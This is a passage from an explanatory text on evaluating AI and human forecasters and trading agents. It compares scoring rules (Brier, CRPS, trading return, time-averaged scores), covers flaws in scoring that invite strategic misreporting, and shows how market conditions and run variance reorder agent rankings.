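If these are the only two possible outcomes, the narrow forecast has the better expected CRPS when the chance of 600 patients is below 25%. Scoring with the threshold of 150 cannot separate the two systems, no matter how many weeks the hospital includes.

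### When better yes/no forecasters give worse distributions

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found a disagreement of this kind across a panel of language models. They paused games of FreeCiv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations compete, wrote a report on the state of each game's world and asked the models to forecast what would happen next. They used the Brier score to grade answers to yes/no questions, such as whether the Romans' treasury at turn 180 would exceed its level at turn 60. For matched questions about quantities, such as how large the treasury would be, the models gave five quantiles (p10, p25, p50, p75 and p90), which were scored with CRPS.

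The researchers then compared forecasting scores with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many public benchmarks to measure general ability. A positive rank correlation means that more capable models tended to forecast better. On the yes/no questions, the correlation was +0.45 across 27 models. On the distribution questions, which were scored at seven horizons (how far ahead the forecast looked), it was +0.67 across 28 models at the shortest horizon and −0.42 at the longest (95% interval −0.72 to −0.02). Someone who used the yes/no results to choose a model for long-range distribution forecasts would have tended to choose a worse one.

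The matched questions still differed, so the format might have caused the reversal. To rule this out, Merrill and colleagues calculated a yes/no probability from the five quantiles, using the median outcome across 55 game worlds as the threshold. They did this for the four quantities that often fell during a game: treasury, territory, population and number of cities. The Brier score for these probabilities correlated with capability at +0.50, and the CRPS of the same forecasts correlated at −0.51.

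The cause was in the upper tail. At p90, the correlation between capability and pinball performance fell from +0.78 at the shortest horizon to −0.57 at the longest, while at p10 it stayed roughly flat. Quantities in the game often grow faster and faster until a war or other shock reverses the growth. More capable models followed the growth more closely and raised their p90, but left their p10 about where it was. When the growth reversed, the outcome fell far below their p90.

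At the longest horizon, the models' p90 forecasts were too low too often, with only 61% of outcomes falling below them instead of 90%. The more capable models came closer to 90%, but they lost on CRPS because their overshoots were so large. Pinball loss at p90 is only 0.1 per unit of overshoot, so an overshoot has to be enormous to outweigh better forecasts elsewhere. In one example from real data, Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices during the hyperinflation of the late 1980s. It noted that a currency reform could stabilise prices but followed the trend anyway, and its median forecasts were about seven million times too high.

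To isolate the cause, the researchers generated 50 artificial epidemics in which infections grew exponentially until a public-health measure cut transmission. The models saw 60 days of growth and forecast up to 210 days ahead. The correlation between capability and CRPS performance was −0.62 across 27 models. In a control with linear growth and a similar sudden drop, it was +0.61 across 30 models, so a crash alone does not produce the inversion. An appendix reports no correlation for the control, which conflicts with the main text, but neither version shows an inversion. Merrill and colleagues conclude that the inversion needs both accelerating growth and a possible crash, though they did not test accelerating growth without a crash.

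The paper's best evidence from real data comes from US measles counts for 1928 to 1962, before the vaccine. It covers all 1,339 combinations of state and season with adequate records, not just dramatic epidemics. The correlation between capability and CRPS performance was +0.64 two weeks ahead, crossed zero by eight weeks and reached −0.42 at 16 weeks, meaning more capable models tended to score worse. Yet at 16 weeks, capability helped at all nine yes/no thresholds tested, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of actual outcomes. The extra CRPS penalty must therefore come mostly from thresholds outside that range, especially case counts far above almost any that occurred. A benchmark that uses only plausible thresholds would miss it.

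Influenza showed no inversion. The correlation was +0.14 across 27 models on recent US surveillance data and +0.22 across only seven models on historical epidemics, neither distinguishable from zero. Merrill and colleagues note that even the most explosive historical flu epidemics had a median overshoot of only three times, well below that of the worst measles outbreaks. The influenza result is evidence against the idea that disease data in general cause the problem.

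The inversion also appeared in COVID-19 cases, US house prices and hyperinflation, with correlations between −0.54 and −0.67. The researchers caution that they chose these three examples because they knew the growth trend had broken, so the results don't measure how often models fail this way in ordinary use. The samples for house prices (19 metropolitan areas) and hyperinflation (12 episodes) are also small. Naming the country and start date in the prompt changed the COVID-19 correlation from −0.49 to +0.39, but naming the hyperinflation episodes made no difference.

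The study is also limited because the researchers mostly observed capability rather than varying it, and more capable models also differ in age and training. They partly addressed this by comparing two sizes of one model, Llama 3.1, each with and without the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Both greater size and assistant training made the long-range forecasts of the artificial epidemics worse.

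Later evidence from the same game points the other way. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, November 2026) put 300 new distribution questions about FreeCiv to 24 models. More capable models did better, with a correlation of +0.59 overall and a positive correlation at every horizon. However, the researchers replayed each game 1,000 times from the moment they paused it, scored forecasts against the spread of results, and divided the scores by fixed scales. They also used different questions and a different panel of models, and any of these changes might explain the new result.

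In the November test, the models' upper quantiles were too low. At 150 turns ahead, outcomes exceeded the p75 forecasts 55.8% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from well-calibrated forecasts. None of the 24 models beat a simple baseline that added the changes seen in other games to the current value. The baseline's error was 0.070 and the best model's was 0.402, so this ranking only orders models that all did badly.

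The May study shows that changing the metric can reverse the ranking of the same forecasts. It also shows that pooling short and long horizons can hide opposite rankings at each, so a leaderboard should publish results for each horizon. The two studies together don't establish that more capable models are generally worse at forecasting long-range distributions.

### Scoring by trading return

Trading returns depend on the betting strategy and the market price as well as the forecast. Prophet Arena publishes both Brier scores and trading returns for the same models, using events from Kalshi, a US prediction-market exchange. For each contract, it spends $1 on Yes if the model's probability is above the market price, and $1 on No otherwise. The average return is the average payout per dollar, so 1 means breaking even.

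*LLM-as-a-Prophet* ranks 23 model versions and the market price on 1,367 events that resolved before 11 October 2025. The table shows seven of the 24 entries.

| Entry | Brier score | Rank | Average return | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 0.184 | 1 | 0.943 | 6 |
| Market price | 0.187 | 3 | 0.899 | 10 |
| o3 | 0.188 | 5 | 0.959 | 5 |
| Grok-4 | 0.189 | 6 | 0.864 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.193 | 10 | 0.982 | 1 |
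| GPT-4o | 0.198 | 16 | 0.970 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.303 | 24 | 0.884 | 14 |

Across the 23 model versions, the rank correlation between Brier score and return is about 0.15. DeepSeek-R1 had a worse Brier score than a forecaster who always says 50%, yet it lost less money than Grok-4. No entry broke even, and since the market price returned only 0.899, trading costs probably explain much of the loss.

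Some of the disagreement is noise. Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok-4 rank first and 21st on return, but their 95% intervals overlap (0.89 to 1.08 and 0.81 to 0.92). Rankings by return can also change quickly. On an early version of the board, o3-mini was making more money than GPT-5, according to eWeek's *Can AI Predict the Future?*, but in the October results o3-mini ranked 12th, behind GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting.

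Ranking models by Brier score and by trading profit could give different orders even with unlimited data, partly because profit depends on the market price. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* gives an example in which an event has a 60% chance and a Yes contract costs $0.50. A model that predicts 45% has an expected Brier score of 0.2625, which is better than the 0.33 of a model that predicts 90%. But the first model buys No because its forecast is below the price, and it loses 10 cents per contract on average. The second buys Yes and gains 10 cents on average.

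Bet sizing is another reason. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026; one author works at Kalshi) describes an event with three possible outcomes. The true chances are 10%, 10% and 80%, the market prices are $0.80, $0.10 and $0.10, and a forecaster says 64%, 32% and 4%. The forecaster is badly wrong but still slightly closer to the truth than the market on the Brier score. Under the Kelly criterion, a formula for maximising long-run growth, the forecaster spends 64, 32 and 4 cents of each dollar on the three outcomes, for an expected loss of 28 cents. If the forecaster instead buys or sells a number of contracts equal to twice the gap between forecast and price on each outcome, the same forecast has an expected profit of 14 cents.

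Gu and colleagues prove that, in a market with enough liquidity, bets sized in this way have a positive expected profit whenever the forecaster beats the market on the Brier score. Every other strictly proper rule has a matching way to size bets. For a yes/no contract with true probability *p*, forecast *f* and price *q*, buying 2(*f* − *q*) contracts gives:

Expected profit = [(*q* − *p*)² − (*f* − *p*)²] + (*f* − *q*)² − liquidity loss

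The part in square brackets is the forecaster's accuracy advantage over the market. The next term rewards disagreement with the price, and liquidity loss is the extra cost when a large order moves the price against the buyer. In the example with a 60% chance, the 90% forecast has an accuracy advantage of −0.08 and a disagreement term of 0.16, so it earns 0.08 before liquidity loss even though it is less accurate than the market.

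*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) simulated AI agents forecasting 350 market questions and subtracted each agent's Brier score from the market's to get an "alpha" score, which is positive when the agent beats the market. Two of the agents copied the market price with random noise added. Their Brier scores were within 5% of the market's 0.1995, but their alphas were negative, at −0.0015 and −0.0077. Only the larger deficit came close to statistical significance (p = 0.05).

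Nechepurenko and Shuvalov argue that an evaluation based on profit could not detect this failure. They didn't test the claim, because their simulation included no trading, but the formula gives it some support. On average, noise unrelated to the truth lowers the accuracy term by exactly as much as it raises the disagreement term. A noisy copy of the market would therefore break even on average before costs, although it forecasts worse than the market. When agents answer the same questions, alpha ranks them in the same order as the Brier score, so it adds a clear zero point but doesn't change the ranking.

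A few large wins can also dominate a return. The University of Chicago's *Breaking new ground in machine learning and AI* reports that o3-mini gave Toronto FC a 30% chance of winning a football match when the market price implied 11%. Toronto won, and the bet paid about nine times the stake. Over 100 bets of $1, this payout would add 0.09 to the average return, about the gap between first and 13th place on Prophet Arena. The same forecast would improve the average Brier score by only 0.003 relative to the market's.

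The exchange affects profits too. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite an experiment in which six models traded real money for 57 days and lost an average of 22.6% on Kalshi but 1.1% on Polymarket, another prediction market. Results can also depend on market conditions during the test.

Profit and probability scores sometimes agree. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) compared forecasts of the 2024 US elections. In the national race and the battleground states, both measures ranked the exchanges first, the bookmakers second and the poll-based models last. The two measures are more likely to agree when the differences in accuracy are large, as long as fees and betting limits don't distort the returns.

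### Matching the metric to the decision

The choice of metric should depend first on the decision the forecast will serve and on which errors would do the most harm. Accuracy is enough if the user will take the top answer regardless of confidence and all mistakes are equally bad. If the user will act when a probability passes a known threshold, a probability score that gives weight to that threshold is better.

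Decisions about how much to buy or reserve depend on a quantile of the forecast. Suppose each empty hospital bed costs $1,000 and each missing bed costs $9,000. The cheapest plan is to reserve the p90 number of beds, and pinball loss at p90 is proportional to the money wasted. With the earlier forecasts, the hospital would reserve 200 beds on the narrow forecast and 600 on the wide one. If 100 patients arrive, the hospital wastes $100,000 with the narrow forecast and $500,000 with the wide one. If 600 arrive, it wastes $3.6 million with the narrow forecast and nothing with the wide one. If empty and missing beds cost the same, the hospital should reserve the median number instead, so a bad p90 wouldn't affect its costs.

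When users have many different cost ratios, CRPS is a reasonable default because it covers every threshold. Merrill and colleagues recommend publishing at least one distribution score alongside any score at a single threshold. If quantities have very different scales, the organisers need to rescale CRPS, or the quantities with the largest values will dominate the average.

Trading return suits a user who will trade, provided that the test uses the same bet sizes, fees and exchange as that user. A trader should also look at a probability score, because a few lucky long shots can hide poor forecasts for a long time. Whatever metric the organisers choose, they can state in one line how it weights errors, for example "p90 pinball loss, which treats a missing bed as nine times as bad as an empty one".

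## Choosing when a changing forecast is scored

A forecaster who can revise an answer may have several forecasts on each question. Someone who said 30% in March and 80% in May has a good or a bad Brier score depending on which forecast counts. Organisers can score the last forecast, the one standing on a fixed day, or every day's forecast, and this choice can change who wins on the same records.

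### Three scores from one history

Suppose a question is open for *T* days. Let *f*(*t*) be the forecast standing on day *t*, and let *o* be the outcome. With the Brier score:

Final score = (*f*(*T*) − *o*)²

Spot score = (*f*(*s*) − *o*)², for a day *s* that is the same for everybody

Time-averaged score = [(*f*(1) − *o*)² + (*f*(2) − *o*)² + … + (*f*(*T*) − *o*)²] / *T*

Log loss or any other scoring rule can take the place of the Brier score.

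Suppose a question is open for ten days and resolves yes. Forecaster E gives yes a 70% chance throughout. Forecaster L gives it 50% for the first eight days and 95% for the last two.

E's final score = (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09

L's final score = (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025

E's time-averaged score = 0.09

L's time-averaged score = (8 × 0.25 + 2 × 0.0025) / 10 = 0.2005

L wins on the final score and E wins on the time-averaged score. The spot score favours E if the fixed day is one of the first eight, and L if it is day nine or ten.

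### Old forecasts and silent days

Time-averaging involves two further decisions. One is whether an old forecast carries forward. Few people would submit the same number every day, so Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* treats a forecast as standing until its author changes it. If forecasts instead lapsed after a day, and days without one counted as 50%, E, who submitted once, would score 0.234 and lose to L, who submitted on days one and nine and would score 0.225. That result would depend on how often each person visited the website, not on what they believed.

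The other decision is how to score days without a forecast. Suppose L had made no forecast until day nine. The table shows L's time-averaged score under four ways of treating the missing days, compared with 0.09 for E.

| A silent day counts as | L's score | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (only days with a forecast enter the average) | 0.0025 | L |
| The average score of the other forecasters that day (here, E's) | 0.0725 | L |
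| A forecast of 50% | 0.2005 | E |
| The worst possible score | 0.8005 | E |

Leaving days without a forecast out of the score gives forecasters a reason to wait. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove a related result about choosing questions. A forecaster whose average Brier score is 0.16 should expect to worsen it by answering any question whose true probability lies between 20% and 80%, even if they know that probability exactly. The same arithmetic applies to days, so a forecaster can protect a good average by forecasting only once the outcome is nearly clear.

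Giving a forecaster who has not submitted a forecast the others' average reduces this advantage but does not remove it, because that average improves as news comes in.

The 50% treatment doesn't help the silent forecaster in this way. Metaculus in effect uses this treatment, because its baseline score is 0 both for a 50% forecast on a yes/no question and for any time before the first forecast.

*A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts* (Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann, 2020) has the harshest treatment, which gives the worst possible score to days without a forecast. It considers two forecasters who both gave 25% to an event that then happened, one from the first day of two and the other only on the second. Cultivate Labs, whose software runs Good Judgment Open, used an accuracy score that ranked the early forecaster behind the late one. Schuler and colleagues thought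 this was wrong because the early forecaster had less information, and their treatment reverses the order. But it also means that a forecaster who says nothing scores worse than one who misleads readers by confidently saying 1%. In a 2025 paper, the same researchers instead scored silence as a 50% forecast, which puts the late forecaster ahead again.

For yes/no questions, 50% seems the most defensible choice when a forecaster hasn't given a forecast, because they have told readers nothing. Benchmarks for AI systems can mostly avoid the problem by requiring a forecast on every question from the first day, which takes a program very little effort.

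### What each score measures and whom it favours

The final score measures accuracy at the end, which suits a user who acts just before the event. It favours whoever checked the news last, and it tends to make everybody look good because many questions are nearly settled by then. According to a comment under *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, the site's crowd forecast had an average Brier score of 0.126 over all times and a lower, better score at resolution. The question with the worst crowd forecast also differed between the two measures. Average Brier scores from two platforms are therefore hard to compare unless both score forecasts at the same moment.

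The spot score comes closest to measuring skill with equal information, because everybody answers at the same time. It favours people who think carefully once and don't have time to update their forecasts. ForecastBench in effect uses a spot score, since all forecasts in a round are due on the same date. Metaculus hides the crowd's forecast for the first part of many tournament questions so that nobody can copy it, and normally takes its spot score when it reveals that forecast. Metaculus has also considered a leaderboard that scores each forecast as it stood after 10% of a question's life.

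A spot score does not measure how well a forecaster revises. The organisers also need to fix the scoring day in advance, since in the example they could choose the winner by choosing the day. They should set it as a share of a question's planned life, not its actual life. On many questions an early close means that the event happened, so a scoring date that depends on the actual close can give the answer away.

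The time-averaged score measures how early a forecaster is right and how well they keep the forecast up to date. Metaculus' *New scoring system* (2016) introduced it to reward players for being right for as long as possible, not just at the end. According to the announcement, a last-minute forecast would now have very little effect. Metaculus later gave a 50% bonus for the final forecast, but dropped it for questions closing after April 2022, partly to encourage accuracy over a question's whole life.

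Metaculus also argues that time-averaging encourages people to update, which gives readers a current forecast whenever they look. It acknowledges that someone with good judgment may get a poor score for lack of time to update. On many questions, updating requires no insight. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening within 100 days, and that chance falls steadily to zero as the days pass without it. If the event doesn't happen, a forecaster who says 20% on the first day and never returns has an average Brier score of 0.04. A bot that lowers its forecast every day to match scores about 0.013. The 0.027 gap comes only from accounting for the days that have passed, yet it is larger than the 0.017 gap between the superforecasters and the best AI systems in the ForecastBench figures used for the index.

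Bots can update their forecasts with almost no effort, so a time-averaged comparison between bots and people favours the bots. That is fair if readers want to know whose forecast to rely on at any given moment, but a spot score is better for comparing judgment.

### How the superforecasting studies treated timing

The IARPA tournament that produced the superforecasters used a time-averaged score to compare teams. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, describe the procedure. Each team had to submit a forecast every day on every open question, so there were no silent days. The organisers averaged the daily Brier scores for each question and then averaged over the questions:

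Mean daily Brier score for a question = sum of its daily Brier scores / number of days it was open

Team's score = sum of its mean daily Brier scores / number of questions

The second average gives every question equal weight. If the organisers had pooled all the daily scores instead, a question open for 300 days would have counted 50 times as much as one open for six.

Individual volunteers could start whenever they liked, so researchers had to decide how to treat the days without a forecast. *Individual foresight* (Schuler, Murmann and colleagues, 2025) lists 22 published studies. Nineteen used a plain Brier score, averaged over only the days on which a person had a forecast. The other three, from 2015, 2017 and 2020, used a mean daily Brier score, which filled a person's missing days with the average score of those who had forecast by then. The mean daily score gives some credit for timing,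 although other studies kept using the plain score until 2023.

Schuler and colleagues then rescored 9,694 forecasters on 498 questions from the tournament. Their scores included one that counts silent days as 50% and others that also give later days more weight. The plain score agreed only moderately with the others, with standardised associations of 0.63 to 0.69, where 1 means full agreement. The scores that accounted for timing had associations of 0.94 to 1.00 with one another. The treatment of silent days therefore made much more difference than the weighting of days.

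The choice also affected a well-known finding. Volunteers who received training in probability, or who worked in teams, did slightly better on the plain score but not detectably better on any of the others. Schuler and colleagues take this to mean that training and teamwork made forecasts more accurate without improving foresight over the whole life of a question. But their test was very strict because they corrected for 29 comparisons per score, so it could have missed a small benefit.

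They recommend a linear time-weighted score, in which day *t* has weight *t*. They argue that forecasting gets easier as the deadline approaches, so late errors are stronger evidence of poor foresight than early ones. If L had moved to 95% on day six instead of day nine, its equally weighted average would be 0.126, worse than E's 0.09, but its linear score would be 0.070, better than E's.

The evidence for this recommendation is weaker than the evidence that silent days matter. In simulated tournaments with 200 forecasters each, the time-weighted scores tracked true skill more consistently than the alternatives. But the simulations assumed that skilled forecasters start earlier, and the advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the assumed links between skill and behaviour. The linear score also separated the superforecaster teams from other people most clearly, but a score that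 penalises silence would do this if superforecasters were simply more active. A user who has to commit money on day two also has little reason to give day ten the most weight.

### Questions that close early

Averaging scores over time can remove the incentive for honest forecasts that a proper scoring rule provides. Suppose a question asks whether an event will happen within 100 days, and everybody knows that it will happen on day 50 or not at all. The question closes on day 50 if the event happens and on day 100 if it doesn't. If the organisers average the daily scores over the days the question was open, each early day has a weight of 1/50 if the event happens and 1/100 if it doesn't.

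A forecaster believes that the chance is 20% and reports *f* on day one:

Expected contribution of day one = 0.2 × (1 − *f*)² / 50 + 0.8 × *f*² / 100

This is lowest where its slope is zero:

0.2 × (1 − *f*) / 50 = 0.8 × *f* / 100, which gives *f* = 1/3

The forecaster therefore does best by reporting 33% on every day up to day 50. After that, the honest forecast is 0%. Over the whole question, reporting 33% gives an expected score of 0.133, compared with 0.144 for reporting the honest 20%.

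Dividing by the planned 100 days fixes the problem, because each day then has a weight of 1/100 whatever happens:

Expected contribution of day one = [0.2 × (1 − *f*)² + 0.8 × *f*²] / 100

This is the ordinary expected Brier score divided by 100, so it is lowest at *f* = 0.2. Every forecaster gets the same fixed score for the days after an early close, so that score can't affect what they report. If it is 0, the expected total is 0.080 for the honest forecaster and 0.089 for the one who reports 33%.

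The distortion grows as the early close moves nearer. If *r* is the number of open days after a yes divided by the number after a no, and *p* is the true belief:

Best report = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *r*)

In Sempere and Lawsen's example, an event has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks, and otherwise the question runs for a year. The forecast with the best expected score is 74%. They also consider a two-year question with a 1% chance of closing after one day and conclude that the best forecast is 99.86%, but they entered 1 instead of 0.01 in the formula. The correct answer is 88%, still far above 1%.

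The distortion pushes forecasts towards whichever answer closes the question early. One IARPA question asked whether Bashar al-Assad would remain president of Syria through 31 January 2012. His departure would have closed it early with a no, so forecasters had an incentive to understate the probability that he would remain.

Sempere and Lawsen found this flaw in the score used by Good Judgment Open and other platforms built by Cultivate Labs. They cite a question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021, where the crowd's early forecasts seemed too high. One question is weak evidence, and they doubt that people were gaming the score. But a flawed score can still mislead honest forecasters, who may treat it as feedback and adjust.

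Good Judgment Inc, the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the problem. It had raised the issue with IARPA during the tournament, but other participants voted against a correction. The company said that its superforecasters' platform uses a proper score.

This raises a question about the project's practice of pushing the crowd's average forecast towards 0% or 100%. Sempere and Lawsen show that the flawed score can reward this even when the original forecast is right. If an event has a 60% chance of happening in the first half of the period a question is open and no chance afterwards, forecasting 75% scores 0.150, while forecasting the correct 60% scores 0.168 (lower is better). They estimate that the effect on the project's findings was small. The project reported that its superforecasters were 35% to 72% more accurate than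 any rival team, a lead too large for the distortion to explain.

The linear time-weighted score has the same weakness if the organisers add up the weights only up to the day a question actually closed. In the example with a 20% chance, day one then counts almost four times as much after a yes as after a no, and the best report rises from 33% to 50%.

Metaculus avoids the distortion by averaging scores up to the scheduled closing date and counting the time after an early resolution as 0. Its help page gives the example of a question about whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030, which can resolve yes at any time but can resolve no only at the end. If the average stopped at resolution, people could gain by forecasting nearly 100% at first and lowering the number later. The drawback is that a forecaster who was right about an event that came early gets a surprisingly small score,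 which the help page also explains.

Even a proper time average can't make people care about a score they will receive years later. Sempere and Lawsen quote a leading forecaster on a question about whether the US government would file an antitrust lawsuit against certain technology companies between January 2021 and January 2025. The forecaster could earn many points soon if a lawsuit was filed, but the question would resolve as no only years later, by which time the forecaster expected not to care. Prizes for the top places can also reward dishonest forecasts. In a simulated tournament with five questions and 30 rivals, a forecaster who knew the true distributions finished in the top three 13.5% of the time by reporting them honestly and 17.3% of the time by distorting two of them. Sempere and Lawsen suggest awarding prizes by lottery, with more tickets for better scores.

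### FutureSim: agents that revise for three months

*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, May 2026) tests AI agents on forecasts that they can revise every day. The benchmark replays the news from 24 December 2025 to 28 March 2026. Agents search articles dated up to the current simulated day, submit or revise forecasts on 330 questions, and then move on to the next day. The questions have no fixed list of answers, so an agent names up to five possible answers and gives each a probability.

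The researchers use a Brier skill score, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared errors over the possible answers. It is 1 for a certain and correct forecast, 0 for no forecast and −1 for a certain and wrong one. An appendix defines a time-weighted version:

Time-weighted score = 100 × sum over questions of (the average daily Brier skill score while the question was open)

Despite the name, every day has the same weight. Forecasts carry forward, and days before the first forecast count as 0.

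The prompt tells agents to maximise this time-weighted score, but the published results rank them by final Brier skill score and by accuracy. Neither the main text nor the appendices give time-weighted scores for each agent, so readers can't tell whether the order would have differed. GPT 5.5 had the best forecasts on the first day and improved throughout, so it would almost certainly have led on both the final and time-weighted scores. Lower places are less certain. DeepSeek V4 Pro started badly and improved a great deal, and a final score reflects all of that improvement while a time average reflects only part of it.

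Both scores reward honest probabilities, so the mismatch mainly affects where an agent should spend its effort. For a good time average, an agent with a limited budget should research all the questions early, while for a good final score it should concentrate on those about to resolve. Goel and colleagues divide by the number of days a question was open, but this doesn't cause the early-closing distortion because agents see each question's resolution date from the start, which a real forecaster usually wouldn't know.

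The rule for scoring missing forecasts had a visible effect. The open-weight models finished with negative scores when they ran in their standard software, so an agent that never submitted a forecast would have beaten them.

In a further experiment, the researchers asked GPT 5.5 each question afresh, one day before it resolved. Its top answer was right 31.2% of the time, compared with 24.8% when it had been maintaining its forecasts since December. The Brier skill score barely changed. The final accuracy of a maintained forecast therefore depends on how well the system kept it updated, as well as on what the system could work out at the end.

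In the other experiment, all the agents started from the forecasts of Qwen3.6 Plus, the weakest agent. GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro then improved by similar amounts, and none reached a score of 0. This suggests that much of GPT 5.5's lead in the main results came from better starting forecasts rather than better revision.

### Agents judged on a long run

The same choice arises for agents that act over a long period instead of forecasting. Suppose two agents each run a simulated shop for ten days. Agent A earns $10 every day. Agent B earns nothing for eight days and then $60 on each of the last two.

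A's final balance = $100, and its average balance at the end of each day = $55

B's final balance = $120, and its average balance at the end of each day = $18

B has the higher final balance, but A, which was ahead on nine of the ten days, has the higher average balance. The final balance already includes every day's profit, so it is the natural measure if the shop will run for exactly ten days. The average balance is what an owner could expect to find if they closed the shop on a randomly chosen day, so it is better if the run might stop at any time.

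Other results don't accumulate like money. If an agent answers customers' messages, the share it answers correctly on the last day leaves out the customers it served earlier, so the average over the run is the better measure. If an agent writes a program and only the finished version will be used, the end state matters, and errors the agent made and repaired along the way count only through the time and money they used.

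A benchmark can serve both kinds of user by publishing the result for each day. Goel and colleagues plot accuracy and the Brier skill score over the whole simulation, which shows changes that a final ranking doesn't show. In their standard software, DeepSeek V4 Pro's forecasts improved substantially over the three months, while Qwen3.6 Plus's probabilities became less reliable.

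## Choosing the period over which systems are compared

Once organisers have settled how to score each forecast or trade, they still have to decide which dates count.

### Why thousands of outcomes can amount to a few

An evaluation period is a sample of the events a system might have faced, and outcomes within it often share causes. In a falling market, for example, most share prices drop together, and one election can settle hundreds of questions about policy.

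Statisticians measure the loss of information with an effective sample size. If *N* outcomes have equal variance and an average correlation of *ρ* with one another:

Effective sample size = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

With 1,000 outcomes and a correlation of 0.1, this gives 1,000 / 100.9 = 9.9, so their average is about as uncertain as the average of ten independent outcomes. Another 1,000 outcomes from the same period would raise the figure only to 9.96, because it can never exceed 1/*ρ*, which is 10 here. For a ranking, the relevant outcomes are the differences between two systems' scores. If both systems misjudge an election in the same way, their errors mostly cancel in the difference.

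Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that a system can benefit from gambling when many questions share a cause. Suppose 100 questions all depend on one election, and either result is equally likely. An honest system says 50% every time and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler picks a winner and gives 90% to everything that would follow from that result, scoring 0.01 if the guess is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. The gambler's expected score of 0.41 is worse, but it still finishes ahead of the honest system half the time. If the 100 questions were separate coin tosses, the gambler would need more than 70 correct guesses to finish ahead, which would happen less than once in 10,000 tournaments.

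Trading results have the same problem. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, ran AI agents on 56 large US shares and collected 9,101 buy or sell decisions. Wang treated all decisions on the same day as one cluster, because the same market affects them all.

The study also estimates each run's alpha, the part of a return left after subtracting what the portfolio's exposure to the market and to styles such as growth shares would have earned. For a typical run of about a year, the standard error of alpha was 7.2 percentage points, so an alpha would have to be at least roughly 14% to be distinguishable from chance. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of time, detecting an alpha of 5% a year would take about (2 × 7.2 / 5)² = 8.3 years.

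### How market conditions reorder trading agents

GPT-OSS-120B's move from last to first in StockBench coincided with a change in the market. Chen and colleagues gave each agent $100,000 to trade 20 large US shares once a day, and compared a falling market (January to April 2025) with a rising one (May to August). Every agent trailed a passive portfolio of the same shares in the falling market and beat it in the rising one. Someone who tested only from May to August would have concluded that AI agents outperform a passive portfolio.

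Part of the reversal may be luck. GPT-OSS-120B's returns had a standard deviation of about 3.2 percentage points between runs, the highest of the 14 models whose variance Chen and colleagues report. In their main test, from March to June 2025, the gap between the best and worst average returns was only 5.3 points.

Wang tested six models in three periods with the same shares, instructions and trading costs. The agents made trading decisions once a week. The table shows average total returns, in percent, from runs in which the agents couldn't see company names or dates. SPY is a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies.

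| | 2026 (to 11 November) | 2022 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +8.1 | +0.4 | +25.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +7.8 | −3.7 | +0.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +7.2 | −5.3 | +16.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +6.3 | −8.4 | +13.7 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +2.4 | +1.4 | +7.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6 | −1.6 | +10.6 |
| SPY | +12.1 | −18.6 | +17.2 |
| All 56 shares, equal amounts | +11.4 | −12.4 | +40.1 |

Claude Haiku 5.5 came fifth in 2026 and first in 2022. GPT-5.6 Luna came second in 2026 and last in 2020. The rank correlation between the 2026 and 2022 orders is −0.09, so neither order would have helped predict the other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first or second in every period, but it had only one run per period.

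Agents that keep different proportions of their money in shares can swap places in a ranking when the market changes direction. Suppose two agents choose shares equally well, but one keeps 30% of its money in shares and the other 90%, with the rest in cash that earns nothing. If the market rises by 12.1%, they gain 3.6% and 10.9%. If it falls by 18.6%, they lose 5.6% and 16.7%, so the cautious agent ranks higher. In Wang's study, the agents held about half their money in shares on average, and exposure to the market and to styles accounted for 78% of the return in the median run. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha.

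### Variation between runs and in how trades fill

Language models sample their answers, so the same agent can trade differently on the same days. Wang compared 54 pairs of runs that differed only in the random seed, which sets the aliases used in runs that hide company names. Returns within a pair differed by 5.2 points on average. In 2026 the average returns of the best and worst models were 8.7 points apart, so a single run cannot rank most of these models.

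If returns are normally distributed across runs, an average gap of 5.2 points between runs implies a standard deviation of about 4.6. With three runs per model, two models would then need to differ by about 7.5 points to be clearly distinguishable, and separating models 2 points apart would take about 42 runs of each. More runs reduce only the noise from run-to-run variation. A hundred runs over 2026 all use the same market conditions, so they give no information about how the agents would handle a year like 2022.

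A simulated period also depends on assumptions about how orders fill. Xue (2026), in *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings*, had five language models and seven simple trading rules trade the same artificial price paths, with 12 decisions per run, and changed only how orders filled. In one setting, orders filled immediately at nearly the observed price. In another, they filled one step later, at a price that moved against the trader, and some filled only in part.

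Xue ranked the 12 traders by Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by its variability, and compared the two orders with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. In calm markets tau was 0.82, meaning that about 60 of the 66 pairs kept their order. In volatile markets tau was 0.21, meaning that about 40 did. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from ninth to second, and a rule that balances risk across assets fell from first to sixth. The 95% intervals for tau are wide and overlap, at 0.48 to 0.94 in calm markets and 0.00 to 0.52 in volatile ones.

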